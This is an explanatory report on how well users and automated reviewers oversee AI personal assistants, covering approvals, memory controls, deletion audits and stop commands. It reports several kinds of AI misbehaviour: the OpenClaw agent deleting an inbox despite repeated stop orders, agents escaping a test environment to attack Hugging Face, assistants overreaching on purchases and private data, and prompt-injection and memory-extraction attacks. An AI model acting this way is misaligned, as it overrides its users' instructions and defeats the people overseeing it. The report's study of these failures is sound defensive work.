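| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
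| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Calling the airport hardly looks like an unwanted action, and nearly everyone approved it. Yan counted it as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many travellers would welcome the call. The same may be true of the insurance. Approving an action in this study therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, and the blocking rates don't measure how much harm was prevented. The pattern remains without the airport call. People who saw every action approved 32% of the overreach, while those with standing rules approved 61% of what they were asked about.

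The study was also limited because participants spent only about 11 minutes on a scripted day, with none of their own money or messages involved. Assignment was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people directly into the standing-rules group. Among the 94 people in the original random sample, the gap between standing rules and asking every time was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

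### Rules that postpone the decision

Standing rules did badly mainly because people didn't use them to settle anything. Of the 140 rules that participants set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Between them, the 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions:

| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Went ahead | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
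| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

The participant had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

"Ask" was sometimes a reasonable choice. A rule against all spending would have stopped the assistant from buying the lounge pass, but also from booking the ride to the airport. That reason for choosing "ask" didn't apply to private information, because no task that day required it. A "never" rule would have blocked both attempts to read it without interfering with any task, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that the assistant would never need the information.

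People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle several example actions. In 56 cases, the assistant later requested approval under an "ask" rule for an action the participant had answered "never" to, and the participant approved 24 of these requests. They may have reconsidered, or they may have found it harder to refuse a polite request with an "Allow" button than to reject the action in advance.

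It is unclear why people with standing rules approved more requests than people who saw every action. Those who had chosen "never" didn't receive requests, so the people answering may have been more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain the whole gap, since overreach went ahead more often among people with standing rules even when we count everything that "never" rules stopped. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's study wasn't designed to test that, and participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs.

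Unlike Yan's participants, experienced programmers seem to commit to rules, though often very broad, permissive ones. The difference may arise because people start with "ask", tire of answering, and eventually click "always allow". An 11-minute session would capture only the start of that process.

Yan suggests that an assistant could use patterns in a user's answers to propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient while still asking about new ones. This should help with overly broad categories. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and not a stable preference. If a traveller has approved 20 hotel messages without reading them, a rule learned from those answers would give lasting permission for messages the traveller never checked. Asking the user to confirm the new rule offers some protection but adds one more request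 to click through.

A "never" rule also works only if the software recognises which actions the rule covers. Yan built a program that sorts an assistant's tools into categories by reading their descriptions, then simulated "never" rules for each kind of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so error rates may be lower in ordinary use. The study with participants avoided this problem by using categories that a researcher had checked by hand.

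### How common bad actions have to be

Yan's rates can go into the earlier formula, which says that a veto is worth having when the harm it blocks exceeds the value of the good actions it wrongly stops plus the cost of attention. People who saw every action approved about 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach. So they blocked 60% of bad actions and 6% of good ones. As in the hotel example, suppose that a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 50. If q is the share of actions that are bad, and attention is free, asking pays when

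q × 0.60 × 50 > (1 − q) × 0.06 × 10

30q > 0.6(1 − q)

q > 0.6 / 30.6 ≈ 2%

Asking for approval of every action does more harm than good if fewer than about 2% of actions are bad. Participants also spent about eight seconds on each request. If that attention is valued at 0.5, the threshold rises to about 3.6%.

The threshold rises much further if people stop reading the prompts. If users still refuse 6% of good actions but catch only as many bad ones as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold is about 7% early in a session and 19% after 50 prompts. These estimates are rough because they combine two studies, but they show how quickly habituation can eliminate the benefit of asking.

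Few assistants are likely to overreach in one action out of 50, let alone one in five, so asking about every action is hard to justify on these numbers. Asking selectively is much easier to justify. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of those is bad and all other actions are fine. Then only 0.08% of all actions are bad, far below any of these thresholds. But if the assistant asks only about irreversible actions, 10% of its requests concern bad ones, well above 2%.

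The 0.8% figure is a model's estimate, and nearly half of those actions were for software engineering. A personal assistant that sends mail and makes bookings will take irreversible actions more often.

### Requests to share personal data

Approval requests also cover the information an assistant sends to other services. A booking site needs the traveller's name, but it may also ask for a passport number that a domestic flight doesn't require.

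In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. Participants first picked the data they thought a task needed. They then chose to share or withhold each item, either always or only this time. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant asked for data that the task didn't require. Every question came with a warning that this might happen.

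Participants shared too much far more often than too little. When they wrongly believed an item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. This error occurs at the understanding step in the chain from mistake to correction, since someone who thinks the airline needs a passport number has no reason to refuse. Even when participants correctly judged an item unnecessary, they shared it about 38% of the time.

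Participants were more careful with obviously sensitive data, sometimes too careful. They withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of the cases where the task required it. Workspace names, which sound harmless, were shared unnecessarily in about 89% of cases.

People became warier when they saw the assistant make mistakes. When it asked for unnecessary data, the share of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to about 79%, and the share who chose "always share" at least once fell from about 83% to 74%. Fewer questions involved unnecessary data, which may explain some of the fall in "always share" but can't explain the rise in "never share". The researchers had asked participants about privacy beforehand to make them more cautious, so people may well share more in ordinary use.

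Wu and colleagues used these answers to build a model that predicts a user's decisions, so that an assistant could ask less often. Its predictions matched the user's own choices 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. A perfect version would therefore spare the user the requests but reproduce all of the oversharing. An attacker might also manipulate the predictions. Brian Sathianathan, a technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, warned that instructions hidden in a document could gradually shift what such a system treats as necessary.

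### Automated reviewers compared with users

If people approve many actions they should refuse, a company can let an automated reviewer make more of the decisions. Meta already does this with Sentinel, the agent that checks Muse's actions online. Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for its main individual and team plans in August 2026, and the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in later versions. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

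Anthropic gives its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but leaves out the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. If the reviewer keeps blocking the agent, the software stops and turns to the user. The company has published several error rates:

| Test of the reviewer | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach by Claude Code | 17% |
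| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, the same ones shown to human testers | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements to the reviewer | 7% |

In a separate sample of 10,000 ordinary actions, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%. With that rate, the 17%, and the same gains and losses as before, the reviewer is worth having if at least about 0.1% of actions are bad, compared with 2% for Yan's participants. Most of this advantage comes from how rarely the reviewer blocks ordinary actions.

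The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach but also the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases (95% interval roughly 9% to 30%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A personal assistant will face this problem constantly, because a request like "Sort out my trip" could authorise a hotel booking, a change of flight or a message to the organiser, depending on who wrote it.

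Automated review also did better in real use, though the evidence is less clear. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

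In a further test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its equivalent. But an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer. The reviewer had almost nothing to catch, so the result is mostly evidence of the models' own resistance to attacks.

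Yan also cites AmPermBench, an independent stress test in which automated permission systems missed some cases when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who checks every action carefully would arguably be less protected if they switched to automated review. Its experiment suggests that few people check that carefully, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that someone who receives two requests a week, both about large payments, also fails to do so.

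Reviewers and users also know different things. A reviewer can tell that nobody asked for a lounge pass, but not whether the traveller would like one. In Yan's study, the reviewer asked users to approve all seven overreach actions and three necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. Blocking all ten would have prevented the overreach but left the traveller without a car. Asking instead let the traveller keep the ride, but people approved nearly half of the overreach.

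For a few kinds of action, a company can avoid this trade-off by setting a firm "never" rule itself. Anthropic's reviewer is designed never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to send them has to switch modes or run the command personally. The company thus makes the commitment that most of Yan's participants didn't make. But such a rule will suit some people badly. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an assistant send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would obstruct a traveller who uses a small specialist booking service, and it would still be too loose for one who doesn't want the assistant to share a passport number with anyone.

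## Checking whether settings, memory pages and off switches are used

Users see approval requests without looking for them, but a setting, memory page or off switch does nothing until someone finds it and changes something. The few companies that have published figures report that very few people do this.

### Rates of use

Firefox is the clearest case. In December 2025, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the new chief executive of its maker, Mozilla, set out plans to add more AI to the browser. Many users objected, and within days Mozilla promised a single button to disable all the new AI features, as Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI ‘kill switch’* reported. Enzor-DeMeo told CNET in June 2026 that 1% of users had blocked AI entirely. Another 3% had turned off only some AI features, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. PiunikaWeb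 reports that the 1% covers both phones and desktops.

We don't know how many users had said they wanted the switch, so we can't conclude, as The Next Web suggests, that most of them either didn't follow through or found some features worth keeping. If they made up 1% of users, every one of them could have used the switch.

One percent of Firefox's roughly 200 million monthly users is about two million people. Firefox's free built-in VPN, which encrypts browser traffic, had 1.5 million sign-ups and about 800,000 active users roughly a month after launch. The comparison is rough because the VPN was still new, but it suggests that any feature people have to find and turn on will reach only a small share of them, even if they like it.

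People who sign up for a personal assistant presumably want the AI, while Firefox is a browser with some AI features, so we expect even fewer assistant users to switch everything off. The 3% who turned off particular features are probably a better guide to how many people would stop, for example, an assistant's background research.

Amazon has reported an even lower rate. Some of its Echo smart speakers had a setting that stopped them from sending voice recordings to Amazon. Amazon withdrew it in March 2025 and said that less than 0.03% of customers used it, Newsday reported. But the setting worked on only three models, for customers in the United States with devices set to English. If the 0.03% is a share of all Alexa customers, most of them couldn't have turned it on. If one customer in 50 could, for example, the rate among those people would be up to 1.5%, close to Firefox's.

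### Controls in 30 AI products

One possible reason for low use is the large number of controls. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) listed and counted every documented control that lets a user, administrator or developer stop or limit what the AI does or what happens to data. They started with 22 large technology and AI companies, 18 of which had an assistant or agent platform open to the public, and read the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for 30 products.

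They found 788, or about 26 per product. The counts for some consumer products were:

| Product | Documented controls |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (app) | 49 |
| ChatGPT | 48 |
| Claude (apps) | 38 |
| Apple Intelligence and Siri | 32 |
| Meta AI | 31 |
| Gemini (app) | 27 |
| OpenAI's dots | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 9 |

A product with more controls isn't necessarily safer, because products with more functions need more switches, and some of the 788 controls cover things like marketing email. Knowing which kinds of control a product has is more useful than knowing how many. The table leaves out products to which a control doesn't apply.

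| Control | Products that offer it |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Turn an AI feature or assistant on or off | 18 of 22 |
| Limit which apps, sites, files and networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before an agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
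| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
| Stop proactive suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 |
| Opt out of review by the company's staff or contractors | 6 of 30 |

Nearly every product lets people delete data it already has, but only a third of the relevant products let them stop the AI from making suggestions or working in the background unasked. The second control matters more for an agent that keeps running after the user closes the app.

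The documentation also often omits a control's default setting. Kochar and colleagues found the default for only 40% of the controls, and for only 19% of those that require a request to the company. A traveller may have to open the setting to find out whether the assistant is already sharing data with a partner.

For the audit, Kochar and colleagues needed an AI model to collect pages, a second agent to recheck them and their own reading to fill the gaps. This is only weak evidence that the controls are hard to find, because a user looking for one switch has a much easier job than someone compiling a complete list, and the audit didn't measure how many taps it takes to reach a control. They recorded what companies document, without testing whether the controls work.

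### How an assistant's memory fills up

Memory is the control most specific to personal assistants, because a browser or a speaker doesn't build up a written account of its owner's health, finances and family in the same way. An assistant can save individual facts in a dedicated store, search past conversations, or do both. Users seldom decide what it saves. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information in their entries.

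Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults. When an assistant remembered facts about them, they didn't have to repeat themselves. Someone who uses a screen reader, for example, has to mention it only once. But assistants also used stored facts where they didn't belong. The interviewer, who is disabled herself, described an assistant that mentioned her typing speed in unrelated emails. An assistant replying to a conference organiser could reveal a diagnosis in the same way.

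Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) showed in *FORGETMENOT* that this can happen with Gemini. They gave it personal details in earlier conversations, then asked it to send emails, with prompts intended to draw those details out. It disclosed the targeted detail in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 details reached the recipient at least once. Ordinary requests would presumably reveal less, but a malicious web page or email could contain similar prompts.

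*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways users can currently limit memory. They can turn it off for the whole account, but then the assistant also forgets the screen reader. They can delete individual saved items, but they first have to discover that the assistant saved them. Or they can open a temporary conversation that doesn't feed into memory, but they have to choose this before they start.

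The last option doesn't help people who realise too late that they have said something sensitive. Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had shared something with an AI assistant and later wanted it forgotten. They recruited only people with this experience, so the study can't show how common it is.

### What the memory page leaves out

A memory page helps only if it lists what the assistant has kept. Jarin and colleagues tested whether it does in June and July 2026, using free accounts with five assistants. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, such as an income, an illness and a favourite food, and worked these details into ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the conversations, left the saved memories in place, and looked for the details in three ways.

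| Assistant | Shown on the memory page | Given in reply to "What do you remember about me?" | Given in reply to questions about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

On average, the memory pages showed about 21% of the details, half the roughly 42% that specific questions brought out. Jarin and colleagues describe the gap as about 20%, which is the difference in percentage points. For ChatGPT and Claude, the general question, which companies' own help pages recommend, revealed even less than the memory page.

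The assistants may have drawn on conversations that the researchers had deleted but the companies hadn't yet purged, so the result doesn't prove that companies keep a hidden second memory. Either way, the assistant can use things that the memory page doesn't list. A few correct answers may also have been lucky guesses. The researchers chose unusual details to prevent this, but asking the same questions of accounts that had never received the details would have been a stronger check.

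The assistants kept more details when a conversation included the word "remember", even if the user hadn't addressed it to them. In another set of conversations, the researchers pasted in text, such as an email or notes, that contained phrases like "remember this", and asked for help with it. The average share of details that the assistants kept rose from 48.9% to 57.6%, and Copilot's share rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. A traveller who pastes in an organiser's email that says "please remember to tell us about allergies" may be giving the assistant an instruction without meaning to.

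### What remains after deletion

Jarin and colleagues next deleted both the conversations and the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail again. The table shows how often the answer revealed the detail in accounts used only for ordinary conversations.

| Assistant | Saved memories left in place | Everything deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
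| Gemini | 10.3% | 0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

These rates are lower than the earlier ones because the earlier ones counted a detail if the assistant revealed it even once. Replika still revealed details in 13.4% of its answers after deletion.

Deletion worked almost completely for Claude and Gemini but made little difference for ChatGPT and Copilot. In the accounts with pasted text, however, Copilot's rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The same Copilot button therefore gave very different results across accounts, possibly because deletion sometimes takes longer than two days to spread through a company's systems. The audit also used only two invented people, too few to rank the products with confidence. It is good evidence that deletion can fail, but it can't reliably show how often that happens with a particular assistant.

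Dots, whose individual memories users couldn't view at launch, weren't among the five assistants.

### Rules for forgetting

People may want more control over an assistant's memory without wanting more switches. Taheri and colleagues asked participants about a toggle for choosing whether the assistant should remember each remark. Four of the eight who discussed the idea rejected it. Participants preferred to control where the assistant could use a piece of information, how long it kept the information and who could see it, and to be able to check its source.

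Xu and colleagues built a tool like this, called Fence. They sorted the things people had wanted forgotten into 15 categories. Some of these, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, don't appear on the usual lists of sensitive data. The user picks categories in advance, and Fence keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. The assistant can still use the information during that conversation, and the user can make exceptions.

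In a trial, 15 people tried both Fence and the usual method of deleting memories afterwards. They found Fence easier to use and more trustworthy, and felt they better understood what the assistant would remember. They particularly valued setting a rule once instead of dealing with each disclosure separately. Unlike the "ask" rules that most of Yan's participants chose, a Fence rule applies automatically unless the user steps in.

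Fence still depends on software recognising a sensitive conversation. Someone who trusts it may speak more freely, and would then lose more privacy when it missed something. The study's participants had all previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were more motivated than most users to set Fence up.

### Four explanations of low use

Low use could mean that people are content with how the assistant works, don't know about the control, find changing it too much trouble, or don't expect it to make any difference. The Firefox figures are compatible with all four explanations.

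The explanation that suits the companies best is that users are satisfied. Enzor-DeMeo takes the low figure as a sign that Firefox's approach works, and the people who turned off only some features evidently wanted to keep others. But a person can be satisfied with a feature because they don't know what it does. Jarin and colleagues' audit suggests that someone reassured by an empty memory page could be wrong about what information Copilot had about them.

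There is good evidence that many users don't know what their assistants store or what the controls do. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google smart speakers in 2019 for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*. Almost half didn't know that the companies kept their recordings permanently and that they could review them. Only a quarter had reviewed any, and very few had deleted any. Xu and colleagues review more recent research, which finds that people only partly understand what AI assistants remember, are often surprised by what the assistants have kept, and often misunderstand what deleting data does.

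The evidence on effort is only indirect. In Taheri and colleagues' study, half of the people who discussed a toggle for each remark declined it, though perhaps not because of the effort. Xu and colleagues' participants were happy to make the effort of setting up rules, but they wanted to do it only once.

Users' resignation about privacy is harder to measure. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, studied about 2.5 million posts from Reddit's largest ChatGPT community, written between December 2022 and July 2024. Some people adjusted their settings and limited what they shared, some asked how the company used their data, some put convenience first, and some regarded the loss of their data as unavoidable. People who discuss ChatGPT on Reddit are probably better informed than most users,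 and the posts predate today's personal assistants, but they show that some people who know about the risk don't expect a setting to help. Given the deletion results for ChatGPT and Copilot, that attitude seems fairly reasonable.

A company could separate these explanations with an experiment. Suppose that it assigns users at random to four groups, with these made-up results:

| What the company does | Share who use the control |
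|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| Tells people that the control exists | 4% |
| Tells them and adds a one-tap button | 12% |
| Does both and shows proof that the control works | 14% |

Here ignorance would explain about 3 percentage points of the low use, effort about 8 and resignation about 2. Most of the remaining 86% would be either satisfied or not paying attention to the message. The split depends partly on the order of the steps, because someone who didn't know about the control and also lacked the patience to find it would respond only once the button appeared. Telling people about a control may also suggest that they ought to use it.

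What low use implies for safety depends on the reason for it. If informed users leave a control alone because its benefits don't interest them, the company has little to fix. If they don't know about it or find the menus too daunting, people it could protect are going without it. If they rightly expect it not to work, making the menu clearer won't help.

### The power of defaults

When few people change a setting, most of its effect on safety comes from its default. Suppose two versions of a product have the same switch for a feature, which causes an average of $10 of harm per year to each user who has it on and none to users who have it off. If the feature starts on and 4% of users turn it off, the average harm across all users is $9.60. If it starts off and 30% turn it on, the average is $3.

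Apple's tracking prompt is the best-known example. Before 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps unless users found and changed a setting. Apple then required each app to ask first. Estimates of how many people agree vary with the method, but more people refuse than ever used the old setting. The prompt doesn't isolate the effect of the default, because it also informs people about the tracking and makes refusing as easy as agreeing.

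A change at OpenAI in August 2025 had a similar effect without asking users to make a choice. ChatGPT users had previously had to pick a slower reasoning model themselves, until GPT-5 began choosing automatically. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Few of the people who now got longer reasoning had been choosing it, though many may have benefited from it.

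Kochar and colleagues demonstrated how default settings affect an agent that books a trip. The agent searches for flights, reserves a hotel room, buys a nonrefundable ticket and gives the airline the user's passport details. The platform also starts tracking fares and subscribes the user to a newsletter without being asked. In one version, the platform's defaults count as consent, and four of these six actions go ahead without the user's approval. In the other, the agent has to ask about anything the user hasn't explicitly allowed, and it declines the action if nobody answers. The researchers wrote both versions, so the demonstration shows what a company could build, not how often real products behave this way.

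If users are asked about everything, they again start approving requests without reading them. Stricter defaults also make useful features harder to start using. If memory is off by default, a blind user has to find the setting before the assistant can remember that they use a screen reader. But that user has to find it only once, while someone who doesn't know that memory is on may never look for the switch.

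A default can also change after a user has checked it. In another demonstration, a user signs up for an assistant that can read files and search the web, and six months later an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks behaviour. Unless the software checks what the user originally agreed to, both new tools are available immediately. Anthropic made a real change of this kind when it moved to automated review in Claude Code. An evaluator therefore has to test the assistant as a new user would receive it, and repeat the test after major updates.

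### Whether a rarely used switch is still worth having

Enzor-DeMeo defends Firefox's switch by arguing that having the choice matters, even if few people take it. This is an argument about autonomy. Whether the switch also improves safety depends on which people use it.

Suppose an assistant has a million users. For 20,000 of them, such as people hiding an address from a violent former partner, memory causes an expected harm of $500 a year each. For everyone else it causes $5. The total is $10 million + $4.9 million = $14.9 million a year. If 1% of users turn memory off and all of them belong to the high-risk group, they avoid $5 million of harm, about a third of the total, but if they are a random mix of users, they avoid only 1% of the total.

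A rate of use can't distinguish between these cases, but companies could do so by asking users why they turned something off, or by comparing use among people with different needs. People with a lot to lose have more reason to search the settings, and Xu and colleagues' participants clearly knew what they wanted forgotten. But many of them knew only afterwards, and someone in danger from a person who shares their account may not know that the assistant is keeping anything. Third parties, such as a colleague whose illness a traveller's assistant remembers, have no switch to use.

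Another argument is that an off switch gives a company a reason not to annoy its users, because they will turn the feature off if it does. Firefox's experience partly supports this, though the pressure on Mozilla came from complaints made before the switch existed. Enzor-DeMeo said the switch was already planned and that he brought it forward because of them. Since then, Mozilla has been encouraged by the 1% figure and is continuing to add AI features. The choices of the 3% who turned off individual features may be more useful, because Mozilla can see which ones people dislike.

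Low use can give a company a reason to remove a control. When Amazon withdrew the Echo setting, it mentioned how few people used it. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) connects the withdrawal with Amazon's plans to expand its generative AI features, which rely on processing in the cloud. The setting conflicted with a new product, and its few users had little power to keep it. A switch probably restrains a company only if many people would credibly use it, or if the company expects a public outcry over its removal.

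The case for keeping a rarely used restricting switch is still strong, because it hardly affects other users and, unlike an approval request, doesn't interrupt them. But a company can't reasonably count it as protection for the 99% who have never touched it.

### What "off" turns off

When Amazon withdrew the Echo setting, it moved the people who had used it to a similarly named one, "Don't save recordings". With the old setting, according to Jackson, the device processed voice commands itself. With the new one, it sends the recording to Amazon, which processes it and doesn't keep it. People who only wanted to avoid a permanent archive lost little, but those who didn't want Amazon to receive sound from their home lost the protection they had chosen.

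A switch marked "off" can do several different things:

| What the switch does | What can continue |
|---|---|
| Hides the feature | The assistant can keep collecting and processing data |
| Stops saving new data | The company still receives and processes it |
| Stops the assistant from using saved data | The company still holds it |
| Stops collecting data | Data from before the change may remain |

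Temporary conversations mostly belong in the second row, with a delay. Kochar and colleagues found that Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. These limits have exceptions. For example, if someone has turned off Gemini's activity record but sends Google feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of that person's chats and may use them to improve Gemini.

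In two of Kochar and colleagues' demonstrations, a switch works as designed but does not stop all processing of the user's data. In one, a user runs eight ordinary searches, such as one about the side effects of a diabetes drug, and software infers facts about the user's health and finances. Turning inference off stops the software from saving these conclusions, but not from drawing them. In the other, an agent researches a phone across eight websites. The sites that respect the user's preference stop recording the visits, but the company that provides the AI model still records all of them.

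Whether users can confirm that deleted data is gone depends largely on where the assistant runs. They can inspect their own computer if it runs there, but they have to trust the company if it runs in the cloud. Firefox's new AI window, for example, keeps its memories on the device, where users can view and delete them, but requests pass through Mozilla's servers.

An outsider can still test part of that promise. The evaluator sets up two accounts and tells only one of them several unusual facts, such as an allergy to a rare spice. The evaluator then turns memory off or deletes it, waits for as long as the company says deletion takes, and asks both accounts about each fact in new conversations. If the first account gives the right answer 12% of the time and the second 2%, about 10 percentage points come from information that should no longer be available to the assistant. The questions have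 to be specific, because a general request to list memories missed much of what Jarin and colleagues found. The test should also include tasks, such as drafting an email to a stranger, because some assistants withheld details when asked directly but revealed them while doing a task.

This test can show that an assistant still uses the information, but it can't detect a copy that the company keeps and the assistant never mentions. Ruling out such a copy requires access to the company's systems.

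## Checking whether the assistant stops and its actions can be undone

An evaluator needs to know how quickly a stop works, what continues afterwards and how much of the damage the user can repair. If an assistant is deleting email or paying for the wrong flight, a stop that takes a minute may come too late, although even an hour's delay rarely matters when someone is turning off its memory.

### The deleted inbox

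Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own computers. She ran it on a Mac mini and could message it from her phone.

The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks before Yue connected it to her real one. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway.

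Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one it labelled a "nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February except emails on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the process there. TechBriefly reported a loss of more than 200 emails, while Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had deleted her entire inbox.

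Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a shorter version when the conversation grows too long for the model to handle at once. She said her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and that her instruction to wait got lost in the process. She didn't think this explained everything. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and that she wondered whether she had missed one.

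If Yue is right about compaction, more weeks of testing would not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger it.

### Asking the model and stopping the program

A language model can't delete an email by itself. It produces a request, and a program with access to the account carries it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that people can therefore halt an agent, whatever the model produces, by cutting the program's connection or revoking its access to the account.

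Yue's instruction to wait was only text for the model to read, so it had no effect once it dropped out of the conversation. If the program had blocked every deletion she hadn't approved, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

Her attempts to stop the agent probably failed for a similar reason. OpenClaw has a stop command that the program itself recognises. PC Gamer quotes a user who told Yue that the single word "stop" would have worked, and notes that she never sent that word alone. If the user is right, the program passed "Stop don't do anything" to the model as an ordinary message.

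OpenClaw's documentation now lists all three of Yue's commands among the phrases that abort a task, and OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* lengthened the list. This should help anyone who types those commands, but someone who types "leave my inbox alone" may still have to rely on the model to stop, whereas a stop button doesn't depend on wording.

| What the user does | What has to work | What may carry on |
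|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to stop | The model reads the message in time and obeys | The whole task |
| Uses a stop button or command | The program receives and recognises it | Background processes and other tasks |
| Ends the program | The user can reach the computer it runs on | Other agents that the program started |
| Revokes access to an account | The user can reach the account settings, and the service enforces the change | Actions the service has already accepted |

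Yue might have been able to stop the deletions by revoking the assistant's access from her phone, but few people would remember where to find that setting while watching their inbox disappear.

Dots run on OpenAI's computers, so their users can't physically switch off the machine and depend on the company's pause button. But a company can keep its stop control outside the computer that the agent operates, whereas an agent that can run any command on someone's Mac mini could, in principle, interfere with the software meant to stop it.

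An assistant that takes stop commands through chat also has to check who sent them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### What continues after a stop

Suppose the traveller presses stop while the assistant is booking a hotel for the wrong week. The command can't reach the program if the phone has no signal. Even if the command arrives, the program may finish its current step before stopping, and that step could be the payment.

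The assistant may also have actions waiting, such as a reply to the organiser scheduled for the morning. It may have started sub-agents to handle parts of the task, and one could still be booking the flight. OpenClaw's stop command ends the current run, clears follow-ups waiting in the same session and stops the sub-agents the run started. It also shows how many sub-agents it stopped, which the user can check. OpenClaw's documentation covers background processes separately.

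Stopping an assistant more forcefully can leave more of it running. AllThings.How's *How to Stop the OpenClaw Gateway Safely* warns that ending the program the wrong way can leave sub-agents running with nothing controlling them.

A stop command can't cancel an action that another company has already accepted. Once the hotel has taken the payment, the traveller has to cancel with the hotel. Sometimes the receiving company can stop an agent when its owner hasn't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. A bank can similarly protect a traveller by blocking a suspicious payment.

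Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators do in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the accident they want to prevent. With a well-designed stop, an assistant halfway through booking a trip would cancel whatever it can and tell the traveller which bookings have gone through.

### Counting the actions that get through

Imagine an assistant that deletes two emails a second. Its owner takes 20 seconds to notice and another 60 to reach a stop that works. By then it has deleted

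2 × (20 + 60) = 160 emails

More generally, if the assistant takes *r* actions a second, the user needs *n* seconds to notice and *s* seconds to reach a working stop, and *k* actions still go through afterwards, the total is

N = r(n + s) + k

Yue's messages spanned about three minutes. If the deletions began around the time of the first message, the assistant deleted more than 200 emails at slightly over one per second, so these made-up numbers are plausible.

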